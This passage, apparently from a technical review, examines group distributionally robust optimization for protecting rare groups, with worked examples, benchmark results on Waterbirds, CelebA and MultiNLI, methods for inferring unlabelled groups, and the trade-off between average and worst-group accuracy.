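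Suppose a bird classifier has a single parameter θ, the weight on the background. Its score is θ over water and −θ over land, and it predicts waterbird when the score is positive. Let θ = 1.85. Each of the four groups has a weight of 0.25, and both step sizes are 0.1.

The algorithm draws a waterbird on land. The score is −1.85, which is wrong, and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^1.85), or about 2.00. The group's weight becomes 0.25 × e^0.2 = 0.305. The four weights now add up to 1.055, so dividing by that sum gives 0.289 for waterbirds on land and 0.237 for each of the others. The gradient of the loss is 0.864, and the new parameter is

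$$\theta = 1.85-0.1\times 0.289\times 0.864 = 1.825$$

If the algorithm had drawn a waterbird over water instead, the loss would have been only 0.15, and θ would have risen to about 1.853. The exception moves θ about seven times as far.

Changes to the weights also accumulate. If the algorithm drew each group ten times and the losses stayed the same, each of the two exceptional groups would have a weight of 43% and each ordinary group 7%. Continued training would bring θ close to zero, where the model ignores the background and guesses. This gives the lowest worst-group loss possible with the background alone, but a real network can do better because it can use the bird.

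Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over training approaches the lowest possible value. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental. Group DRO's extra computation takes under 5% of training time.

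### The 2019 experiments

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, group DRO with standard settings reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as ordinary training.

They then tried two forms of regularisation. One was a strong penalty on the sum of squared parameters, 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The other was early stopping, which ends training before the model fits every training example. They trained for one pass through the data instead of 300 for Waterbirds, one instead of 50 for CelebA, and three instead of 20 for MultiNLI.

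| Worst-group test accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

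Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI. With early stopping, group DRO had an average accuracy one to three points lower than ordinary training.

The objective makes little difference under standard settings because the model fits all of its training data. By the bound used earlier for camera D, when the average training loss is 0.0001, the loss on waterbirds on land is at most 0.0086. The average loss and the maximum group loss are both nearly zero, so neither objective changes the model much. The generalisation gap remains, but the training loss does not measure it.

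Waterbirds is a partial exception. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by 17 points under standard settings, although both models fitted every training image. Models that fit the same data can differ because their training took different paths, and the group weights may have led the group DRO model to learn better features early on. Sagawa and colleagues do not discuss the difference, and it did not appear on the other two datasets.

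A strongly regularised model cannot fit every group perfectly, so the training objective affects which groups it fits well. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training fitted 97.6% of all training images but only 35.7% of those in its worst group, while group DRO fitted 97.5% of its worst group. Because the penalty also shrank the generalisation gap, group DRO kept most of that accuracy on new images.

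### Adjusting for group size

Even with the strong penalty, the gap was larger for small groups. On Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

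$$\min_f\ \max_g\left\{\widehat{R}_g(f)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. The square root comes from standard bounds on the generalisation gap, which shrink roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. With C = 2, which gave the best validation result on Waterbirds, the additions are as follows.

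| Group | Training examples | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.034 |
| Waterbirds over water | 1,057 | 0.062 |
| Landbirds over water | 184 | 0.147 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.267 |

Suppose the training loss is 0.30 for landbirds on land and 0.10 for waterbirds on land. The adjustments raise these losses to 0.334 and 0.367, so training concentrates on waterbirds on land even though the model fits them better. In ordinary training, these adjustments would have no effect because they would add a fixed amount to the average loss regardless of the model's predictions.

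The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. The improvement was smaller on CelebA because its smallest group has 1,387 examples and its gaps were already more even across groups. With C = 4 on Waterbirds, the adjustment overcompensated, helping the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

The adjustment makes up for a small sample without adding information to it. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives a guarantee for group DRO that depends on the size of the smallest group. Replacing one photograph of a waterbird on land changes 1/56 of the terms in its group's average loss, compared with 1/4,795 of the terms in the overall average used in ordinary training.

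### Reweighting compared with group DRO

Simple reweighting also gives rare groups more influence, but it fixes the weights in advance. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group DRO. They implemented reweighting by sampling every group equally often, which has the same effect as weighting each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training data. They tuned the penalty and stopping time for every method, and the size adjustment for group DRO.

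| Worst-group test accuracy | Ordinary | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks. It differed from group DRO by 3.4 and 5.6 points on these tasks, which is 1.5 to 2 standard errors if the two measurements are independent. The 13-point difference on MultiNLI is much too large to be test noise. Reweighting did worse than ordinary training there, apparently because it overemphasised the rare groups at the expense of the others.

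Group DRO raises a group's weight only while the model's loss on that group is high. A group's size is a poor indicator of how much extra weight it needs. The chest X-rays with surgical hardware, for example, were uncommon but easy to classify, so giving them extra weight would have helped little.

Could better fixed weights do as well as group DRO? If the loss is convex, the answer is yes. Some set of fixed weights then has the group DRO solution among its best models, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For other losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues prove this with a counterexample that has two data points, simplified here to three possible models:

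| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO selects model C, which has a loss of 0.6 on both points. If the points instead have fixed weights w and 1 − w, the weighted loss is 0.6 for model C, 1 − w for model A and w for model B. The smaller of 1 − w and w is never above 0.5, so minimizing the weighted loss always selects A or B, each of which has a loss of 1 on one point. With a convex loss, a model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points, so group DRO would not select C.

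The counterexample proves that the two methods can differ, but it does not explain the MultiNLI result, for which the researchers tried only one set of weights. In later comparisons, group DRO's advantage was often small. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists 78.6% for group DRO and 77.7% for resampling on Waterbirds, and 89.0% and 87.4% on CelebA. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists published results of 70.0% for group DRO and 72.0% for balanced sampling on CivilComments.

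### Regularisation and memorisation

These results seem to conflict with Feldman's argument that an accurate learner has to memorise rare examples. Regularisation limits memorisation, yet strongly regularised models had the best worst-group performance.

Regularisation alone hurt the rare groups, as Feldman's argument predicts. Under ordinary training, the strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, and early stopping lowered it to 6.7%. Worst-group accuracy also fell on CelebA, though only slightly with the penalty. Accuracy on rare groups rose only when the researchers combined regularisation with group DRO.

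The linear example with photographs and private features suggests why. Memorising 50 exceptions in that example took less total weight than giving up the background shortcut. A strong penalty keeps the private weights too small to memorise the exceptions. Ordinary training then leaves the exceptions misclassified, because they hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO has to classify them correctly, because their loss is the objective, and the solution that does this with the least total weight relies more on the bird and less on the background.

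The regularised group DRO model thus still fits nearly all of the rare training images, but mostly with features that also work on new images. For waterbirds on land, the generalisation gap was 40 points under ordinary training with standard settings and 15.4 points under group DRO with the strong penalty. This gap roughly equals Feldman's average memorisation score.

This works only if such shared features exist, as they do for waterbirds. Feldman's theory is about groups whose labels a model cannot infer from the rest of the data, and a penalty strong enough to prevent memorisation would also prevent the model from learning those groups. A long-tailed dataset can contain both kinds of group, so one regularisation strength may not suit them all.

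### When the groups change

Group DRO protects against any mixture of the training groups, but not against changes within a group or against groups missing from training. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

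*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tries to guard against such changes by training on harder examples. Before updating the group weights, the algorithm shifts each training example in the direction that most increases the loss, with a penalty on large shifts. It then uses the shifted examples to update both the group weights and the model.

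A missing group is a more serious problem than a rare one. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 82.2% on Waterbirds, but only 27.6% when the training data contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds over water. With only the two common groups left, the background matches the label in every training photograph, so a model can reduce the worst-group loss by relying on the background instead of the bird.

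Group DRO can still help when the groups don't match the shortcut exactly. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment but defined the groups using lipstick instead of gender. They also added four attributes unrelated to the shortcut, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used those four groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

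### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have improved only slightly on the 2019 results. The table compares methods that use a pretrained ResNet-50 and have at least some group labels.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Group labels used to fit the model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (2019 figures) | Training set | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| SCER, from Park and colleagues | Training set | 91.2% | 91.4% |
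| DFR | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ProME, from Wang and colleagues | Validation set | 93.1% | 89.3% |

SCER adds a penalty to the worst-group loss. It averages the network's internal features for each group and computes two directions from those averages. The spurious direction is the difference between backgrounds within a class, and the core direction is the difference between classes on the same background. The penalty discourages the classifier from relying on the first and encourages it to rely on the second. In the theory behind it, the worst group's error is usually

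$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12 s-\tfrac12 c\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s and c measure the reliance on the spurious and core directions. With c = 3, cutting s from 1 to 0.5 reduces the error from 15.9% to 10.6%.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes a trained network and refits its last layer on balanced groups from held-out data. ProME does the same for several versions of a network and keeps the best one. Wang and colleagues also varied the data used to refit the last layer. On Waterbirds, refitting it on the training set, which has 56 waterbirds on land, gave 73.8%, while refitting it on the validation set gave 92.5%. On CelebA, whose smallest training group is much larger, the difference was only 1.8 points. A few more examples of a rare group, or a few that the network was not trained on, can evidently matter more than the choice between the leading methods.

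For MultiNLI, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still lists group DRO's 2019 result of 77.7%.

Differences of one or two points in these comparisons mean little, because results for group DRO vary far more. On Waterbirds, they include 90.6% in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), 89.9% in *SAGE* (2026), 82.2% in the background-swapping experiment and 78.6% in Park and colleagues' comparison. Tuning is the most likely reason for the spread, since Sagawa and colleagues' own results ranged from 76.9% to 91.4% depending on the regularisation and size adjustment. SCER is therefore either 12.6 points better than group DRO on Waterbirds or slightly worse, depending on the baseline. On CelebA, these sources all report results between 88.9% and 89.3% for group DRO.

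Published figures may also not carry over to other set-ups. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports large gaps between its own worst-group accuracies and published ones, but the two are not directly comparable. Its methods, including a version of group DRO, refit only the last layer of a network trained in a deliberately simple way, and it uses a different evaluation set.

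A better pretrained network can also matter more than the training objective. *$A^2$* (2026) reports 94.9% on Waterbirds for DINOv2, an image model with 1.1 billion parameters, without using group labels. A version with 21 million parameters reached 78.7% with the same method. Both used only the centre of each picture, where the birds in this dataset tend to be, so the crop removed much of the misleading background.

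## Many tiny groups and groups without labels

Most of the evidence for group DRO comes from datasets with four to six groups, where the smallest group has 56 training examples. If 100,000 examples are spread over 1,000 groups by a power law with alpha = 1, the rarest group has 13. The objective is the same for any number of groups, but the algorithm then has to find the worst of a thousand groups with very little data on most of them. Often the groups are also unlabelled.

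### Group DRO on long-tailed domains

*On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (Yang, Wang and Katabi, 2022) compares about twenty training methods on images from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each domain has its own class imbalance, so horses may be common among the cartoons and rare among the photographs. The natural group is a pair of domain and class, and the test sets contain equal numbers of images from every pair. The table shows accuracy on the worst domain.

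| Dataset | Possible pairs | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 20 | 53.6% | 54.1% |
| PACS | 28 | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| TerraIncognita | 40 | 67.4% | 66.6% |
| OfficeHome | 260 | 71.3% | 68.7% |
| DomainNet | 2,070 | 29.4% | 25.9% |

Group DRO beat ordinary training by half a point on VLCS, less than the variation between runs, and did worse on the other four datasets. The drop was largest on the datasets with the most pairs, though these datasets also differ in many other ways.

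On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, group DRO reduced accuracy mainly on rare pairs. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.7% on pairs with over 100 training images, and from 66.1% to 38.9% on pairs with fewer than 20. On benchmarks like these, group DRO usually treats each domain as one group. If it did so here, it raised the weight of whole camera locations, where the common species still dominated the loss. That would explain why group DRO failed to help the rare pairs, but not why it did so much worse than ordinary training. The experiment would also be weaker evidence about training with 2,070 separate groups.

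Methods that balance the classes did far better. Retraining only the last layer, with every class drawn equally often, gave 83.9% on the rare pairs. BoDA, which Yang and colleagues propose, gave 91.7%. It pulls together the network's features for the same class in different domains, so a species' thousand images at one location can help the network recognize it at another where it has only ten. BoDA pulls the rare pair towards the common one much more strongly than the reverse, because the average of ten images is a poor estimate of where a class's features lie. In a test with two sets of digit images, the features of new images from a rare pair were closer to those of the same digit's training images in the other set than to those of its training images in their own set.

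### Why the worst of many groups is hard to find

Each extra group adds to the number of training steps that theory can guarantee to be enough. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, give a standard bound for convex losses between 0 and M. With m groups, T steps and the best step size, adjusting the group weights adds at most

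$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}}$$

to the worst-group loss, provided that every step gives an estimate of every group's loss. Going from 4 groups to 1,000 then takes five times as many steps. If each step reveals the loss of only one group, the usual analysis adds a factor of √m to the bound, and the number of steps grows about 1,250-fold. These are upper limits, so real training may need far fewer. But the algorithm does have to visit a group to learn how the model is doing on it. In random batches of 256, the rarest of 1,000 groups at alpha = 1 appears about once every 29 batches.

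The estimates are also noisy. Suppose 500 groups have 13 examples each, and the model's true error rate is 10% on every group. On fresh samples of that size, about three groups would show five or more errors by chance, an error rate of at least 38%. An algorithm that gives more weight to the groups with the highest measured error would concentrate on those three, although they are no harder than the rest. A long training run averages out the noise from small batches, but not the noise from which 13 examples are in the dataset, because training reuses the same examples.

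Label errors are especially harmful because they move examples from large groups into small ones. The Waterbirds dataset has 3,498 training images of landbirds on land and 56 of waterbirds on land. If 1% of those landbirds were mislabeled as waterbirds, the smaller group would gain 35 images, and more than a third of its labels would be wrong.

A model that can memorise will fit these images and learn nothing useful from them. But group DRO works best with strong regularisation, which prevents this. The loss on a mislabelled group therefore stays high, and its weight keeps growing. Suppose one of 1,000 groups keeps a loss 0.5 above all the others, and the algorithm updates every weight at each step with a step size of 0.01. That group's weight starts at 0.1% and reaches 13% after 1,000 steps and 96% after 2,000. By then, almost all the training effort goes to a group on which the model cannot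 improve.

### Keeping the weights from collapsing

One remedy is to penalise the weights for moving away from uniform. If λ is the strength of the penalty, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance from uniform, the worst-case weights are

$$q_g=\frac{e^{L_g/\lambda}}{\sum_h e^{L_h/\lambda}}$$

where L_g is the loss on group g. A single group can now dominate only if its loss is well above the rest. How far above depends on the number of groups. With λ = 1, a group with a loss of 2.0 gets 60% of the weight against three groups with losses of 0.5, but only 0.45% against 999 such groups. A penalty that suits four groups would therefore almost ignore the worst of a thousand. Lowering λ to 0.22 would give that group half the weight, but it would also make the weights much more sensitive to noise.

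*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) trains a chest CT classifier with a penalty of this kind. The four classes are two types of lung cancer, COVID-19 and healthy. Splitting each class by gender gives eight groups, and only five of the 734 training scans are from women with squamous cell carcinoma. The table shows F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. The comparison method, focal loss, gives more weight to hard examples regardless of their group.

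| Training | Women with squamous cell carcinoma | Average over classes and genders |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 0.46 | 0.777 |
| Group DRO, no penalty | 0.53 | 0.804 |
| Penalty strength 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.759 |
| Penalty strength 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.787 |
| Penalty strength 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.815 |
| Penalty strength 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.787 |

The scores are too erratic to support Johnny and colleagues' conclusion that a strength of 0.5 is the right balance between protecting the worst group and keeping training stable. F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.64 could come from as few as three and seven correctly identified women, respectively. The scores also come from the validation scans that the researchers used to compare the settings.

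More fundamentally, the penalty has no effect in the published equations. The formula that updates the weights does not include it, and it does not depend on the model's parameters, so it adds nothing to the model's gradient. Unless the code differs from the paper, every penalty strength should give the same result apart from chance. The algorithm also puts the rare group at a disadvantage. If a batch contains no scans from a group, the algorithm counts that group's loss as zero, and the group's weight shrinks when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. With random batches of eight scans, the five-scan group would appear in only about one batch in 19.

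Smoothing the loss estimates addresses noise more directly. Panaganti and colleagues tried this in reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, where a language model writes several answers to each problem and learns from which ones are correct. A group's weight depends on a running average of its loss, which combines 12% of the current step's loss with 88% of the previous average. Under the published settings, if a group's loss stays 0.5 above the others, its weight settles at about 1.4 times theirs. In ordinary group DRO, that ratio would grow at every step.

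They first ran a small test on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the share of problems in the worst group that the model solved on its first attempt.

| Training | Worst-group success | Groups with substantial weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.9% | – |
| Plain group DRO | 37.7% | about 12 |
| Smoothed group DRO | 39.6% | about 24 |

Plain group DRO accounts for about two thirds of the 5.7-point gain. The brief description of this test does not define the groups. It also does not report the variation between runs, so the remaining 1.9 points from smoothing could be due to chance.

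In their main experiments, Panaganti and colleagues avoided having many groups by sorting the problems into ten bins based on how often the model had recently solved them. They moved problems between bins as the model improved. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose for all three model sizes, from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. These figures are averages over several benchmarks, so they don't show how performance changed on any rare type of problem.

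Unlike ordinary classification, reinforcement learning of this kind also limits the effect of impossible or mislabelled problems, which contribute almost nothing to learning whatever their weight. The learning signal for an answer depends on how its reward compares with the average reward for the same problem. If the model fails a problem every time, all the rewards are equal and the signal is zero.

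*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* instead allows for error in each group's data, using the shifted training examples described earlier. Its main experiment predicts income from census records, with six groups defined by race and income. The smallest group has 501 people, about 1% of the data. The training data had equal numbers of people at each education level, while the test data kept the natural mix. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 8% for ordinary training, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the new method. Accuracy varied between runs by about 4 points for group DRO and 6 for the new method, so their ranges overlap.

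Groups of 500 are still large compared with those in the tail of a power law, so the experiment mainly tests changed data. The algorithm also applies the same penalty on shifts to every group, even though smaller samples represent their groups less reliably.

### When the learner can choose where to sample

Much of the difficulty comes from having a fixed dataset. In multi-distribution learning, by contrast, a learner can request examples from any of m groups, and must find a single model whose worst error over those groups is within ε of the best possible. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) traces this work back to 2017 and notes that it assumes nothing about how the groups are related.

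Let d be the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the available classifiers are. Collecting enough examples to learn every group separately takes about dm/ε² examples. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao showed in 2022 that a learner that chooses where to sample can do much better when the set of classifiers is finite. In 2024, Binghui Peng and a team led by Zihan Zhang independently extended the result to any set with a finite VC dimension. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is

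$$n\approx\frac{d+m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The number of examples needed now grows with d + m instead of d × m. Learning the shared classifier takes about d/ε² examples, drawn from all the groups together. Measuring the error to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples for each of the m groups. Like group DRO, the algorithms raise the weight of groups with high loss, but they then draw new examples from the reweighted mixture instead of reusing old ones.

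With d = 100, m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, learning each group separately takes 10 million examples, while choosing which groups to sample reduces the total to 110,000. That total includes about 100 examples from every group to measure its error. A power-law dataset of the same size has too few examples from most groups, and reweighting cannot add more. At alpha = 1, only about the 147 largest groups have an expected count of at least 100, and at alpha = 2 only the 25 largest do.

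Dwork and colleagues study how many groups a learner must sample to do well on groups it has never seen. If some available classifier has an error rate below a target by some margin on every group, the required number of groups is at most roughly proportional to d times the logarithm of one over the margin, however many groups exist.

The guarantee may not protect the rare groups in an open-ended tail, because it allows a small fraction of groups to fail and measures that fraction by how likely the learner is to sample them. Suppose the learner samples from the 1,000 groups according to a power law with alpha = 2. The 754 rarest groups then have a combined probability of 0.19%, so a guarantee that allows 1% to fail would permit failure on all of them.

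### The worst fraction of the data

In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a way to protect every group above a minimum size without knowing what the groups are. They were worried about a feedback loop. If a speech recogniser works badly for a minority, some of those users stop using it, so the next dataset contains fewer of them and the next model works even worse for that minority.

The simplest version of the idea minimises the average loss on the worst fraction s of the examples, which equals

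$$\min_t\left\{t+\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-t)_+\big]\right\}$$

Here ℓ is the loss on an example, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The best threshold t is the loss that separates the worst fraction s of examples from the rest. For instance, if ten examples have losses of 3, 1 and eight times 0.1, and s = 0.2, the objective is 2, the average of the two highest losses. A group with a share of at least s cannot have an average loss above the objective, since the worst fraction contains the highest losses. Hashimoto and colleagues squared the amount by which each loss exceeds the threshold, which gives a more conservative objective.

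Rare groups require a tiny s. To cover the rarest of 1,000 groups at alpha = 1, s must be about 0.013%, or 13 examples in a dataset of 100,000. If 1% of the labels are wrong, that dataset also contains 1,000 mislabelled examples. These tend to have high losses, so 13 of them can fill the worst fraction, and the model then trains on label errors instead of the rare group.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* reduces this problem by averaging first. The user chooses attributes such as age and race. A second model predicts the average loss for each combination of attributes, and the method takes the worst fraction of those averages. One mislabelled patient then matters only as part of an average over similar patients. The attributes can also suggest a minimum group size, s. In a dataset on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the least common race among patients aged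 50 or over makes up 5% of the data, so 5% is a natural choice.

This method evaluates trained models. Training a model on the same objective is harder because a deep network can overfit so much that its training losses are little help in identifying the hard combinations.

### Inferring groups from a model's mistakes

Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, uses a model's early errors as a clue to group membership. It trains an ordinary model briefly and lists the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model from scratch with those examples repeated many times. On Waterbirds, the first model relies on the background, so many of its errors are birds on unusual backgrounds.

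The list also includes mislabelled examples. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 has 500 exceptions to a shortcut and 100 wrong labels, and the first model gets exactly those 600 wrong. Using each of them 20 times raises the exceptions' share of the training data from 5% to 47%, and the wrong labels' share from 1% to 9%. The extra exceptions may help more than the extra wrong labels hurt. With only 50 exceptions, however, the wrong labels would make up 16% of the data and the exceptions 8%. Groups in the tail of a power law often have far fewer examples than the dataset has label errors.

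GEORGE, the method from *No Subclass Left Behind*, clusters a trained network's features within each class, then trains a second network using group DRO with the clusters as groups. It can find only differences that the first network's features preserve. A group of 13 examples is also unlikely to get its own cluster among 100,000, and if a few mislabelled images form one, group DRO will concentrate on it.

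ProME, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, makes a much coarser split. After some ordinary training, it averages the features of each class into a prototype and measures how much closer each example is to its own class's prototype than to the other's. It then splits the data at the median of this measure and trains the network to have similar losses on both halves. Exceptions to a shortcut should land in the half with weaker matches. But even a perfect split can only double their share, from 5% of the full dataset to 10% of that half on Waterbirds. For a group of 13 in 100,000, the share would rise from 0.013% to 0.026%.

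ProME averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels, though the figures come from papers with different protocols. Much of ProME's accuracy comes from the group labels in the validation data, which it uses to refit the last layer. In one controlled comparison, splitting the data with the network being trained, instead of a fixed earlier one, raised worst-group accuracy from 69% to 79%, but refitting the last layers brought both versions to between 90% and 91%.

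Methods that avoid group labels in training thus often need them later:

| Method | Group labels for training data | Group labels for validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Every example | To choose settings |
| Worst fraction | None | None if the minimum size is fixed in advance |
| Just Train Twice | None | To choose settings |
| GEORGE | None | None if its clusters stand in for the groups |
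| ProME | None | To fit the last layer and choose the model |

Validation labels matter because these methods have settings that cannot be chosen by average accuracy, such as how long to train the first model and how often to repeat its errors. Labelling a validation set takes little work for ProME's benchmarks, which have 4 to 16 groups. But with a thousand groups and alpha = 1, a random validation set of 10,000 has an expected 1.3 examples from the rarest group. The group with the lowest validation accuracy will then usually be one with only one or two examples, all of which the model got wrong, so settings chosen by that score are chosen largely by luck.

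## The trade-off between average accuracy and rare groups

Even a developer who knows the groups and has enough validation data may have to accept lower average accuracy to improve accuracy on the rare ones. In the 2019 experiments, group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by one to three points. Other changes to training have improved accuracy on every group. Whether a trade-off is unavoidable depends on how flexible the model is and how much information its inputs contain.

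### When the trade-off is forced

Suppose a model must give the same number c in every case. The right answer is 0 in 99% of cases and 1 in the other 1%, and the loss is the squared error. The loss is then c² on the common group and (1 − c)² on the rare one, and the average is

$$0.99\,c^2+0.01\,(1-c)^2=0.0099+(c-0.01)^2$$

| Prediction c | Common group | Rare group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
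| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.0100 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training sets c to 0.01, which almost ignores the rare group. Worst-group training sets it to 0.5, which cuts the rare group's loss to about a quarter but multiplies the average loss by 25. As c rises between these values, each further reduction in the rare group's loss adds more to the average. Moving c from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the rare group's loss by 0.02 and adds only 0.0001 to the average. Moving it from 0.49 to 0.50 lowers the rare group's loss by about 0.01 and adds about 0.01 to the average. With any smooth loss, the first small moves away from the best average add little to it, because the average is flat at its minimum.

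A model that can tell the groups apart predicts 0 for the common group and 1 for the rare one, and has no loss on either. In an intermediate case, the input contains a clue that identifies the group correctly with probability a. A model trained for worst-group performance then predicts a when the clue indicates the rare group and 1 − a otherwise, which gives both groups a loss of a(1 − a).

| Reliability of the clue | Ordinary training, rare group | Ordinary training, average | Worst-group training, both groups |
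|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0.98 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.0092 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.26 | 0.0050 | 0.0099 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Protecting the rare group adds 0.005 to the average loss when the clue is 99% reliable and 0.24 when it is useless. The trade-off therefore comes from missing information, or from a model too simple to use the information it has.

Model capacity also matters in practice. SharpDRO, a method that gives extra weight to the most badly corrupted images, had been tested only with large networks, on data where the hardest images were also the rarest. In *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent*, Holland and Hamada (2024) tested it with less expressive models, and its performance dropped dramatically.

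### Choosing the training mix in advance

A developer who controls data collection can choose the mix of examples before training. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, prove that a uniform mix gives the lowest worst-case error over all sufficiently spread-out test distributions on a known domain. A distribution is sufficiently spread out if its entropy is within a set amount of the maximum. They assume that training can reach the same error rate, below one half, on any training distribution.

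A model's errors on groups that are rare in training add little to its average training error. Suppose the domain consists of 1,000 equally large groups and the model's error rate on its training mix is 5%. If the mix was uniform, the model can fail completely on at most 50 groups. If the mix followed a power law with alpha = 1, it can fail completely on the 312 rarest groups, and with alpha = 2, on the 988 rarest. A test distribution that favours the failed groups lowers accuracy more when there are more of them.

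Uniform training is still risky, even though it is the best choice. If the 50 groups the model fails on turn out to be the most common ones in use, and group frequencies in use follow a power law with alpha = 1, the error rate rises from 5% to 60%.

The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful, because models sometimes learn faster from power-law data than from uniform data, as in the arithmetic and state-tracking experiments. Loukas and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not account for the learner's inductive biases or the gap between training and test error, and that it matters less when the developer knows something about the test data.

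Reweighting an existing dataset towards uniform has a further cost. Loukas and colleagues bound the error on uniform data after reweighting, and one term of the bound is

$$2\beta\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where β is the largest weight, n is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 100,000 examples, 1,000 groups and δ = 5%, this term is about 0.12 at alpha = 1 but 25 at alpha = 2. Since the loss in this theorem cannot exceed 1, the second figure guarantees nothing. They suggest capping the weights or making them less unequal, which gives up some protection for rare groups to make the estimate more reliable.

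Uniform training also makes no use of what a developer knows about the skew. Majumdar (2023), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, examines the price of relying on such knowledge. Let θ describe the world the learner will face, let π(θ) be the weight the learner's prior gives it, and let R(σ, θ) be the risk of learner σ there. The "prioritized risk" is

$$\inf_{\sigma}\ \sup_{\theta}\ \pi(\theta)\,R(\sigma,\theta)$$

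If this quantity is at least β, every learner has a risk of at least β/π(θ) in some world θ. For example, if β = 0.1 and the prior ranges from 0 to 1, a learner that keeps its risk below 0.1 wherever the prior is at least one half must have a risk above 0.2 in some world where the prior is below one half.

Majumdar applied this to the 400 combinations of map and target in Zipf's Gridworld. The learner does not know the exponent θ, which lies between 0 and 5 and has prior weight exp(−(θ − 2.5)²). It sees a sample of environments and picks one of a set of policies, each already trained on a particular exponent. The lower bound was higher with 5 policies than with 50. To do as well near an exponent of 2.5, the learner with fewer policies must therefore do worse at other exponents. This is the same effect as in the single-number example, with the short list of policies limiting capacity.

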